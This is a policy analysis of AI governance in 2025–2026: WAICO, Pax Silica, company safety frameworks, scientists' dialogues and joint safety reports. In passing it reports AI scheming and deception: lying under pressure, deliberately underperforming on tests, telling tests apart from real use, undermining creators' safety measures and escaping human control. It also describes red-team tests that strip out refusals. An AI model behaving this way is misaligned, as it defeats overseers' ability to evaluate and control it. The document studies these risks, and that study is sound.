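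### WAICO: from a speech in Shanghai to a treaty

China's Premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. The conference also released an action plan for global AI governance. The full text, Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The plan encourages cross-border open-source communities and calls for technical safety guidelines for them, so Chinese officials were at least aware that openness raises safety questions.

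Foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said at the time that the new organisation would first draft technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that autumn. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Chinese officials were stepping up preparations and inviting all parties to take part.

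Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before the next World AI Conference opened. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) names signatories from Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, and records that Guterres attended. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists eight more countries that signed later that month, Dominica on 30 July and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July.

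Most governments need approval at home before a treaty they have signed binds them. China's legislature approved the WAICO agreement in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first to do so of the 38 founding members WAICO had by then. WAICO therefore had a headquarters city and a long list of signatories but was not yet fully operating.

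The organisation will have a Council of all the members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, at least two-thirds of the members must be present for the Council to make a decision, and they try to reach consensus. If every effort fails, a draft passes with the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting.

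With 38 members, a quorum is 26, and 18 of those 26 could take a decision for the whole organisation. That is fewer than half of the members, and under the rules China could be outvoted. But China, the host country, proposed WAICO, has far more AI expertise than almost any other member and will presumably pay much of the cost. Magliveras expects the decision-making article to cause some problems in the early stages. He also notes that the agreement does not detail the powers of the Council's chairperson, which the members will have to settle in their rules of procedure.

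### What WAICO's members agreed on safety and open source

WAICO's members want to promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI" and to reduce risks, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) by SESEC, the office of a European standards expert stationed in China. But none of the three work priorities SESEC lists is about safety. They are building capacity, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it (which includes "the joint building of open-source ecosystems"), and supporting the UN. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), by RCC, a telecoms body of former Soviet states, lists the main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting an open-source ecosystem.

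So the members have taken a position in favour of open source, whereas the governments at Bletchley and Seoul took no position on it. In these accounts, safety is a general aim, with no test for whether a model is dangerous and no duty to check a model before publishing it. The priorities also leave out the ethical guidelines that Ma Zhaoxu put first in 2025. These could return through the work on standards, because a technical standard can include safety requirements. The founding agreement leaves that decision to the Council.

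Chinese leaders offered some concrete help alongside the launch. The Center for International Security and Strategy's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), notes for a Tsinghua University podcast, mentions 5,000 places on AI training courses for people from developing countries. China's economic planning agency published an action plan covering computing, open ecosystems and security. In his address, as People's Daily (2026) printed it, Xi asked how safety could be guaranteed once algorithms take part in decisions, then urged countries to encourage open source and sharing.

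Some Western experts in the Brookings discussion described WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a set of clear commitments and said that few high-level figures had signed. They also thought China had done more for developing countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. This is persuasive, because a ministry in Lusaka or Vientiane can download a Chinese model today without joining anything. But depending on China for models is risky, because WAICO does not oblige Chinese companies to keep publishing weights, and the same experts noticed that these companies, under commercial pressure, were moving towards staged releases and a mixture of open and closed models.

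SESEC's list of 37 members includes 13 African countries, among them South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia and Algeria. Ten of the 13 were original signatories, so the remark that few African countries took part is wrong. The list does not include the United States, Canada or any EU country.

### Pax Silica and the June 2026 statement

Pax Silica was created to address a different problem, the dependence of advanced AI chips on minerals, machines and factories in many countries. A government that controls one step in production can hold up the rest. The US State Department launched the partnership in December 2025 to coordinate trusted suppliers of semiconductors, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Governments join by signing a short declaration that is not legally binding. The State Department coordinates the work and calls the summits, so the partnership looks more like an informal group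 led by one member than an international organisation.

The American-led partnership held its second summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that ten new partners signed the declaration, bringing the total to 24: the EU and three of its members (Germany, Greece and the Netherlands), five Latin American countries (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and Kazakhstan. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement, and more than a dozen affiliated countries took part without becoming full signatories.

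The summit also produced a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which the United States and 34 other countries signed. This is a separate document, and signing it does not make a government one of the 24. The signatories aligned themselves with a "pro-growth approach to AI". The statement took the partnership beyond chips and minerals to how governments should treat AI itself, and American officials repeated its position in Geneva ten days later.

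Pax Silica's funding is small so far. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The projects would build a system that certifies where chips and minerals come from, so that customs officers can clear trusted shipments faster. Panama's ports and customs service will try it first. Several experts at Brookings asked what else Pax Silica had to offer, since it has no public roadmap.

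Many signatories wanted a guarantee of continued access to American frontier models, which the declaration doesn't contain. They had reason to worry, because earlier in the summer the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, showing foreign customers that it could interrupt the supply of models as well as chips. Gulf governments had already learned in 2023 that it could interrupt their supply of chips.

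### Where the Gulf states signed

Oman is the only Gulf state on SESEC's 7 August 2026 list of WAICO members. Qatar and the UAE signed the Pax Silica declaration in January 2026. No Gulf state was among the ten that joined in June. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Kuwait had not signed the WAICO agreement by August. Saudi Arabia signed a separate AI partnership with the United States in November 2025.

A government can also follow WAICO's work without joining, because the Council may admit any state as an observer. The Council had probably admitted no observers by November, when only China had approved the treaty. Once observer status is available, it would suit the UAE or Saudi Arabia well, since observers hear the discussions without taking on the obligations.

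Omani officials described joining as a way to balance East and West. Ali Al Shidhani, the undersecretary who signed for Oman, said his country had presented its views at technology forums in both (Ameerudheen, 2026, *Oman signs agreement establishing global AI cooperation body*). Oman had taken part in the UN dialogue the week before. Al Shidhani also expected membership to bring Oman knowledge, research and the latest technology. That is an ordinary reason to join for a small country with no national champion like G42 or HUMAIN, and it need not imply a preference for Beijing.

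Dependence on American chips may partly explain which Gulf states joined the Chinese-led WAICO. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building data centres that depend on American licences, and neither joined. Oman has much less to lose. But Kuwait and Bahrain also stayed out, though they have no giant American chip projects to protect. Some governments may have waited to see what WAICO would become.

The UAE also belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, Russia, India and Brazil. It joined in January 2024. Saudi Arabia was invited along with the UAE but had not completed its accession by July 2025, when the BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro. The leaders wanted the UN at the centre of global AI governance, respect for each country's laws and sovereignty, and help for developing countries to build their own capacity. WAICO, which Li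 Qiang proposed less than three weeks later, shares most of these aims.

A year later, seven of the ten countries that were full BRICS members at Rio had joined WAICO. The UAE, India and Egypt had not, and the UAE and India had joined Pax Silica instead. The Emirati government had endorsed principles close to China's in a non-binding statement, but it did not join an organisation headquartered in China. It still kept its Chinese cloud suppliers. Gulf states seem to hedge mainly through purchases and investments, while their formal memberships favour one side or the other.

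Kazakhstan has gone further than any of them by signing both the Pax Silica declaration, in late June, and the WAICO agreement, on 16 July. A government can evidently belong to both, at least for now. If the UAE, a Pax Silica member, stays out of WAICO, that is a choice about its relations with Washington or about WAICO's usefulness.

### Do the rival bodies split the field?

Several of the experts at Brookings feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would entrench the view of AI governance as a contest between two camps. The most practical damage could come through technical standards. Suppose Indonesia adopts a standard written by WAICO, and a company in Abu Dhabi wants to sell an AI system both there and in Germany, where EU rules apply. If the standard and the EU rules define a serious risk differently, the company has to test and document the system twice. A large firm can afford that,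 but a small one may choose a single market. SESEC asks whether WAICO's members will adopt Chinese-led standards in practice, because most of them have little technical capacity of their own.

Defenders of the present arrangement answer that the bodies do different jobs. The UN gathers evidence and gives every government a hearing, WAICO offers training and technology to developing countries, and Pax Silica secures supplies of chips and minerals. They argue that a training course in Shanghai does not conflict with a customs pilot in Panama. Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony, and WAICO lists support for the UN among its tasks. One speaker at Brookings compared the UN to an orchestra conductor, who coordinates the players without replacing them.

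Defenders of this division of labour have the better case for 2026, though partly because WAICO has written no standards and Pax Silica has written no safety rules, so companies do not yet face duplicate requirements. The two groups compete more over customers. American officials want other countries to buy American systems, while Chinese officials offer open models at low cost. According to the Brookings discussion, several firms had begun to use Chinese models where American ones were less accessible or affordable, or to mix the two. The division of labour will be harder to defend if WAICO's Council starts to write standards, or if Washington makes access to its best models depend on which organisations a government has joined.

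Dangerous open-weight models are outside the remit of all these groups. The UN panel can describe the risk but has chosen not to recommend what to do about it. WAICO's members have agreed to support open source, and the partners in the June statement have agreed to favour growth. None of them has a committee responsible for considering a common test before model weights are released.

Experts at Brookings did not expect the UN General Assembly to achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident involving an open-weight model. The two governments agreed on an incident channel that month in their own talks.

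## Company safety pledges in the Gulf, China and the West

Sixteen companies promised to stop their own dangerous models when they agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. None of the summit declarations commits a government to stop a dangerous model. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists all sixteen. Two are from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII). Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up also known as Z.ai, is the only one from China, and Mistral is from France. The others are nine American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, two South Korean companies and Canada's Cohere.

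The organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025). MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, days before the Paris summit, along with Nvidia and the American start-up Magic. None of the resulting twenty signatories is a Saudi organisation, and HUMAIN did not exist at the time.

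### What a signatory promised

The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Each company undertook to do five things with its frontier models:

1. Assess the risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider foreseeable misuse and how well the safeguards work.
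2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models are.
3. Describe how it will keep risks below those thresholds, for example by changing a model's behavior or protecting unreleased weights from theft.
4. Say what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. If nothing brings the risk back down, the company will "not develop or deploy" the model at all.
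5. Publish all this in a safety framework before the Paris summit, and report publicly on how it is carrying the framework out. It may hold back dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but should share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

The fourth promise is the strongest, but each company largely controls whether it ever applies. The company picks the thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and decides whether a model has crossed one. It faces no penalty for getting this wrong. The promises also cover only models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a company that trails the leaders can argue that it has no frontier model to assess.

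### G42's framework

G42 published its framework in the week before the Paris summit, as The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 launches new AI safety framework amid global concern* (2025) reported. Two non-profits helped G42 write it: METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and SaferAI, which works on risk management. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces much of the framework's text alongside text from other companies' policies.

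G42's framework sets thresholds for biological and cyber risks. A model crosses the biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or if it could help design new weapons with much greater potential for damage. It crosses the cyber threshold if it could automate powerful attacks that cause critical damage. G42 mentions autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible additions. Without them, the framework has no threshold for loss of control, one of the two main dangers in the Bletchley Declaration.

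Testing has two stages. G42 first runs the model on standard benchmarks related to the danger. If the model does worse than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. This sensibly saves work for a company behind the leaders, though it relies on the other model's evaluation being right. If the first stage is inconclusive, G42 tests the model in depth. The testers use special prompts, extra training and software tools to get past refusals and bring out everything the model can do. They may test a model built for Arabic or Hindi in that language.

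The results determine which safeguards a model needs. G42 has two scales of four levels each, one for deployment (protection against misuse by customers) and one for security (protection against theft). At level 1, a model needs no special safeguards. At deployment level 2, even a determined user should not be able to get weapons advice reliably, and G42 relies on prompt filtering and real-time monitoring to prevent this. At level 4, the safeguards have to withstand state-backed attackers.

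G42 must pause further development of a model's capabilities if it cannot reach the security level the model needs, and must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the required deployment level. "Restrict" is weaker than the Seoul text's wording, since a company could restrict a model to a few large customers and still be deploying it.

The Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of four G42 executives, oversees all this. The chief responsible AI officer leads it, and the other members are the heads of responsible AI and technology risk and the general counsel. They investigate breaches and pass serious ones to the company's executive committee, which also approves changes to the framework. The board is therefore useful for catching mistakes, but it would struggle to stop a release that the company's leaders wanted. The outside check is an annual review. Aletihad reported at the launch that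 G42 had also promised a transparency report.

### Comparison with Google DeepMind and Shanghai

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. The table draws on METR's excerpts from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2025, and on the company's own outline of version 3.1, from April 2026. The third column covers the framework that Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI published in 2025, as described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* and the first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

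| | G42 | Google DeepMind | Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose models | Its own | Its own | Any developer's |
| Risks | Biological weapons, cyberattacks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, wider harm to society |
| Trigger | Capability threshold | Critical capability level | Yellow line as a warning, red line as the limit |
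| Response | Higher levels of deployment and security safeguards | Safeguards, a recommended security level and internal approval | Tighter control past the yellow line, suspension past the red |

Google DeepMind covers more ways a model could go wrong without being misused. It also requires more justification before a release. Once a model reaches a critical level for misuse, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the safeguards are good enough, and an internal body must accept it. But some of the protection depends on what competitors do. Google DeepMind recommends security level 4 for a model that could fully automate its AI research, but says the whole field must adopt this level.

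The Shanghai framework has the widest scope of the three. Its users first work out where a model will operate, who or what might cause harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They then compare test results with the yellow and red lines. Researchers in Shanghai have applied it to seven areas, including cyberattacks, self-replication and "scheming", which covers lying under pressure and deliberately underperforming on tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests for newer models in February 2026.

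Chinese researchers, like Western laboratories, have red lines and a way to test for them, but the Chinese researchers' red lines are not backed by a developer's promise. Shanghai AI Lab did not sign the Seoul commitments, and when its researchers find that another company's model has crossed a red line, that company has no duty to suspend anything.

### The pledge by 17 Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed a joint safety pledge. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by China's industry ministry, organised it. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both this pledge and the Seoul commitments.

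In AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the companies promised to appoint someone responsible for safety, have experts attack each model before its release or update, protect data and infrastructure, tell the public about a model's limits, and do safety research. Singer found that some of the wording matches the Seoul text exactly, and he thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese commitments. He sees them as part of a pattern in which Chinese institutions launch a domestic version of an idea before or alongside an international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

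The Chinese pledges are similar but omit the most demanding commitments. The companies promised to define "realistic" baselines for risk, but not to hold back a model that exceeds them or to publish a framework. For large models, they prioritized testing general reasoning and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law, and did not mention weapons. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive while the Chinese government was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

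However, the Chinese pledge includes a promise that the Seoul text lacks, to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". Nobody specified which measures would be appropriate, but the companies that publish many of the strongest open-weight models had accepted that publishing them calls for some safety measures.

The pledge may also matter more than a voluntary promise elsewhere, because the ministry backs it. Singer points out that a self-discipline pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 became a basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

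In July 2025 the China AI Safety and Development Association issued a revised version of the commitments at the World AI Conference. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) prints it in Chinese and English. The revision adds promises to study how people might misuse AI in high-risk situations and to cooperate internationally. The drafters kept the substance of the open-source clause and added no detail. They dropped a reference to "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, so the revision is stronger on misuse and weaker on loss of control. It still contains no promise to stop. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the state think tank that led the work, planned to follow up with disclosures and tests.

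### Who published a framework

METR's March 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes published policies from twelve of the twenty Seoul signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. TII, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, Mistral and the American company Inflection AI had not published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither document as a framework for severe risks.

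METR counted again nine months later, in December 2025, and found the same twelve companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) had just compared eight developers and named frameworks for five Western ones but none for Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. One of the missing companies may have published a framework since METR's second count, but the visible activity in 2026 has been among companies that already had one. Anthropic, for example, reached version 3.4 of its policy, the fifth version that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

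The Seoul pledge probably changed what some companies did. Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety policies in 2023, so the pledge cannot explain theirs. But G42 and Meta both published theirs in the days before the Paris deadline, and Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) presents its framework as fulfilling the pledge. G42 is the clearest case in the Gulf of a company that accepted an international norm and then wrote a detailed policy to match. TII signed the same text but had published no such policy by the end of 2025.

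### How tightly the frameworks bind

A company can publish a weak framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers were at SaferAI, which had helped G42 with its framework.

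Such industries have had decades to work out their rules, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The low scores are harder to excuse given their second comparison, in which a company that copied the best practices already found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median.

Most of the weaknesses concern decisions that would be costly for a company. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" even for a step as serious as a pause, and leave it unclear who has the final say. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic admitted to being "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Most of the companies have no dedicated risk executive. Anthropic scored 75% on that point, and G42 scored 25% because it mentions a similar role without describing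 it in detail. Some companies also appear to have weakened their commitments without a clear justification, although the Seoul signatories had promised to explain any change publicly.

By the end of 2025 two jurisdictions had turned parts of the promise into law. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice, which requires them to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The jurisdictions they list include neither China nor any Gulf state, so only G42's own pledge commits it to following its framework.

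### When the company gives the weights away

At Seoul, TII's chief executive, Najwa Aaraj, welcomed the commitments and in the same statement described the institute as "committed to open source its large language models". The wording of the commitments allows open release, because the signatories promised to protect only "unreleased" weights.

Signatories also promised to keep checking whether their safeguards are adequate and to add more where needed. After release, TII cannot do that for copies of Falcon on other people's computers. So the developer of an open-weight model has to keep the whole promise before publication, and has only one chance to make the "not deploy" decision.

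G42's two scales fairly clearly rule out publishing the weights of any model that needs security level 2 or higher. In its own summary, the company mentions open-source release only at level 1, and from level 2 upward it has to make it highly unlikely that a malicious group could obtain the weights. If G42 trained a model that needed level 2 because it could guide a beginner towards a biological weapon, the company could still sell access through its own servers, with filters and monitoring, but it could not publish the weights.

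Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion. Under version 3.0, a model that has reached a critical level may still count as an acceptable risk if the company judges that "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Meta's rules appear stricter, since a model at its "high" threshold is not for release and one at its "critical" threshold should not be developed further, but Meta defines these thresholds by what a model would "uniquely" enable. A model would therefore not meet the definition if another company had already published one with the same dangerous ability. Measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry, as Stelling and colleagues warn, and with open weights the lowering would be permanent.

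These companies' best option is to test the model as an attacker would use it, with the refusals trained away and good tools attached. G42, Meta and OpenAI all describe tests of this kind. OpenAI adds that one round of testing gives only a lower bound on what people may later get a model to do. Companies that publish a model's weights release it on the basis of that lower bound. If another test six months later finds that the model can do more, they cannot tighten access as they could with a closed model.

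Stephen Casper, who worked on the International AI Safety Report, said in Washington in February 2026 that developers of closed models have "a pretty rich toolkit" for safety. For open models, he thought the main bottlenecks were in managing and governing risk, more than in unsolved technical problems (Xu, 2026, *Experts examine AI's potential risks*). If he is right, published frameworks matter most for companies that release weights, and five of the six signatories without a framework in METR's counts (TII, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and Mistral) are known for doing so. Open release can't fully explain the missing frameworks, since Meta and Nvidia also publish weights and have frameworks. Some of the five may think their models are not advanced enough for the pledge to apply.

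That argument is harder for MiniMax to make now that HUMAIN has built humain-m3 on MiniMax's work. HUMAIN never signed the Seoul commitments, and MiniMax signed but had published no framework by December 2025. Unless either company publishes its thresholds before HUMAIN releases the weights of humain-m3, outsiders won't be able to know what test result would have stopped the release.

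## Scientists' dialogues and joint scientific reports

Participants in the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), held in Beijing in March 2024, signed a list of red lines for AI as individuals. The signatories included the Canadian computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zhang Peng, the founder of Zhipu AI, which signed the Seoul commitments two months later. The Chinese and American governments have never signed a comparable list together.

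Scientists from China and the West also contribute to two joint reports. The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research, and the International AI Safety Report summarises what researchers already know.

### How the meetings produce agreement

The organisers invite people in a personal capacity, so a professor at Tsinghua University can agree to a statement's wording without committing the Chinese government to it. The talks are closed, which lets participants try out an idea or concede a point without the press reporting it. They then draft a statement together and publish it under their names. Anyone who signs risks their reputation on the text, and colleagues at home can ask them to defend it.

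At the Beijing meeting, the scientists spent the first day discussing technical issues and policy, and agreed on the red lines. On the second day they presented the list to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, records that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though organisers would be unlikely to report a negative reaction.

Scientists' dialogues on AI safety are usually compared to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* likens IDAIS to Pugwash, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats Pugwash as a model for AI researchers. Pugwash began in 1957 and did not win the Nobel Peace Prize until 1995, so the comparison is generous to IDAIS, which began in 2023.

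*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, says that such talks can help each side learn what the other fears and create contacts for later negotiations. But assurances given today are an imperfect guide to how a state would behave once AI had given it overwhelming power.

A personal signature doesn't bind the signer's employer either. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the next IDAIS statement, which asked developers to prove their most capable models safe before releasing them. At the end of 2025, METR found no published safety framework from Zhipu.

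### Five IDAIS meetings

Four people convened the first dialogue: Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI laboratories, runs the series.

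**Oxford, October 2023.** The organisers date this meeting to 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened. It took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, although Noema places it at Bletchley. The scientists warned that malicious people could easily get past the safety filters on existing models and that future systems might escape human control altogether, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. They also asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but the Seoul commitments, which companies signed seven months later, contain no spending figure.

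The second statement, from Beijing in March 2024, listed red lines that no AI system should cross. Systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss. They also should not mislead their creators about how likely they are to cross one of these lines. Unlike the Oxford statement, the list gave regulators something to test for. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended, said there was "remarkable agreement" on the red lines, according to Silicon UK.

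**Venice, September 2024.** The scientists then turned to the institutions that could enforce red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they proposed three processes:

- National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting and emergency plans.
- Developers would have to submit a safety case for any model above a set level of capability. For models past an early-warning threshold, a government could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further or deployed it.
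- Governments and philanthropists would fund research on verification, meaning ways to check a developer's or another state's safety claims without exposing secrets.

The scientists suggested that countries could make access to their markets conditional on compliance. On its own, the Venice text is much clearer about remedies than about risks, as Futurism complained, but the scientists referred readers to the Beijing red lines for the dangers. The bigger weakness is that they asked for a quantitative safety case while conceding that the science needed to control very advanced systems did not exist yet.

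The fourth meeting, held in Shanghai in July 2025, was about deception. Earlier statements had mostly treated loss of control as a future risk, but the scientists now wrote that some existing systems had already shown the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety measures. They asked for red lines that outsiders could verify, mandatory safety evaluations and research into systems that are safe by design. The signatories included Dan Hendrycks, an American researcher who advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference. Hinton and Yao also met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary and a Politburo member. The official accounts of that meeting mention safety, but not which risks the two sides discussed.

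The latest statement, from scientists who met at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, is about people using AI as a weapon. The scientists predicted that non-state actors with very little capacity of their own would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely, and that biological misuse would follow more slowly. The full text is in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

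They proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and write these levels into "a legal compact" because voluntary promises were not enough. They thought delays mattered most for open-weight models, since nobody can reverse their release. For biological risks, they recommended removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight models and making it compulsory to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

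The London statement was probably the most politically astute of the five. The US and Chinese governments both fear criminals and terrorists with powerful hacking tools, and none of the cyber recommendations limits what the two governments' own hackers may do. The scientists could therefore ask for cooperation without asking either government to give up its own cyber weapons.

Drafting joint statements in two languages can introduce discrepancies. The English version of the London statement gives the stakes as "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation gives them as hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives.

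### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus grew out of the quarrel at the Paris summit. Euronews (2025) reported that Singapore's government did not want to wait a year for the next summit, so it held a conference of researchers on 26 April 2025 to show how much they still agreed on. The resulting report divided safety research into three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment.

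Singapore held a second conference on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026) and their fellow writers based *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* on the 2025 edition, the International AI Safety Report and other recent lists of research priorities. They sent a draft to a steering committee of 14 and to everyone at the conference, then revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comments. The final version came out in July.

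Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft contributed alongside staff from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Other contributors came from the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes, the EU AI Office, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank. The list of contributors includes nobody from CAISI, the American testing body. Researchers at American and Chinese companies can still reach agreement when the US government does not take part.

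The 2026 version added a fourth area, societal resilience, because misuse and accidents were growing despite efforts to prevent them. It also made the safety of open-weight models a priority. A new companion report on AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) sets out ten principles, including that people should be able to interrupt an agent and trace what it did.

Casper and Mindermann explain the breadth of agreement by comparing AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share information about safety. Sharing a better test for dangerous abilities gives a rival little commercial advantage, and an accident anywhere can damage the whole industry.

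The agreement was also easier to reach because the writers left policy out. Two companies can both want more research on controlling agents and still disagree about whether a government should be able to stop a release. Contributors commented on a draft, which is weaker evidence of each one's views than a signature on a short IDAIS statement. The writers concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger reasons to use them.

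### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared account of the scientific evidence, and Bengio has led the work since then. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition of the *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit.

A writing team of more than 30 people produces the text. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an advisory panel nominated by governments and international bodies. The writers consider all the comments, decide which to accept, and have full discretion over the content. They make no policy recommendations.

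States approve summit declarations line by line, but they only advise on the report. This protects findings that governments might find awkward. But a government can nominate a panel member and later ignore the report, because neither the panel nor the governments endorse its conclusions.

The report's printed list of nominating bodies consists of 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. China, Saudi Arabia and the UAE are on it, and the United States is not. However, researchers at American universities wrote much of the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

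The team focused the second edition on risks from the most capable models and dropped subjects such as copyright and bias, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel. They found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so developers might miss a dangerous ability before release. Several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

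A careful review takes months, a long time in this field. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that take a person half an hour. In April, the scientists in London, Bengio among them, wrote that frontier systems could do in hours coding work that takes expert teams weeks. The first measure concerns reliability and the second the best performance, but an official who had read only the February report would still have been badly out of date by spring.

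### Do the same few people sign everything?

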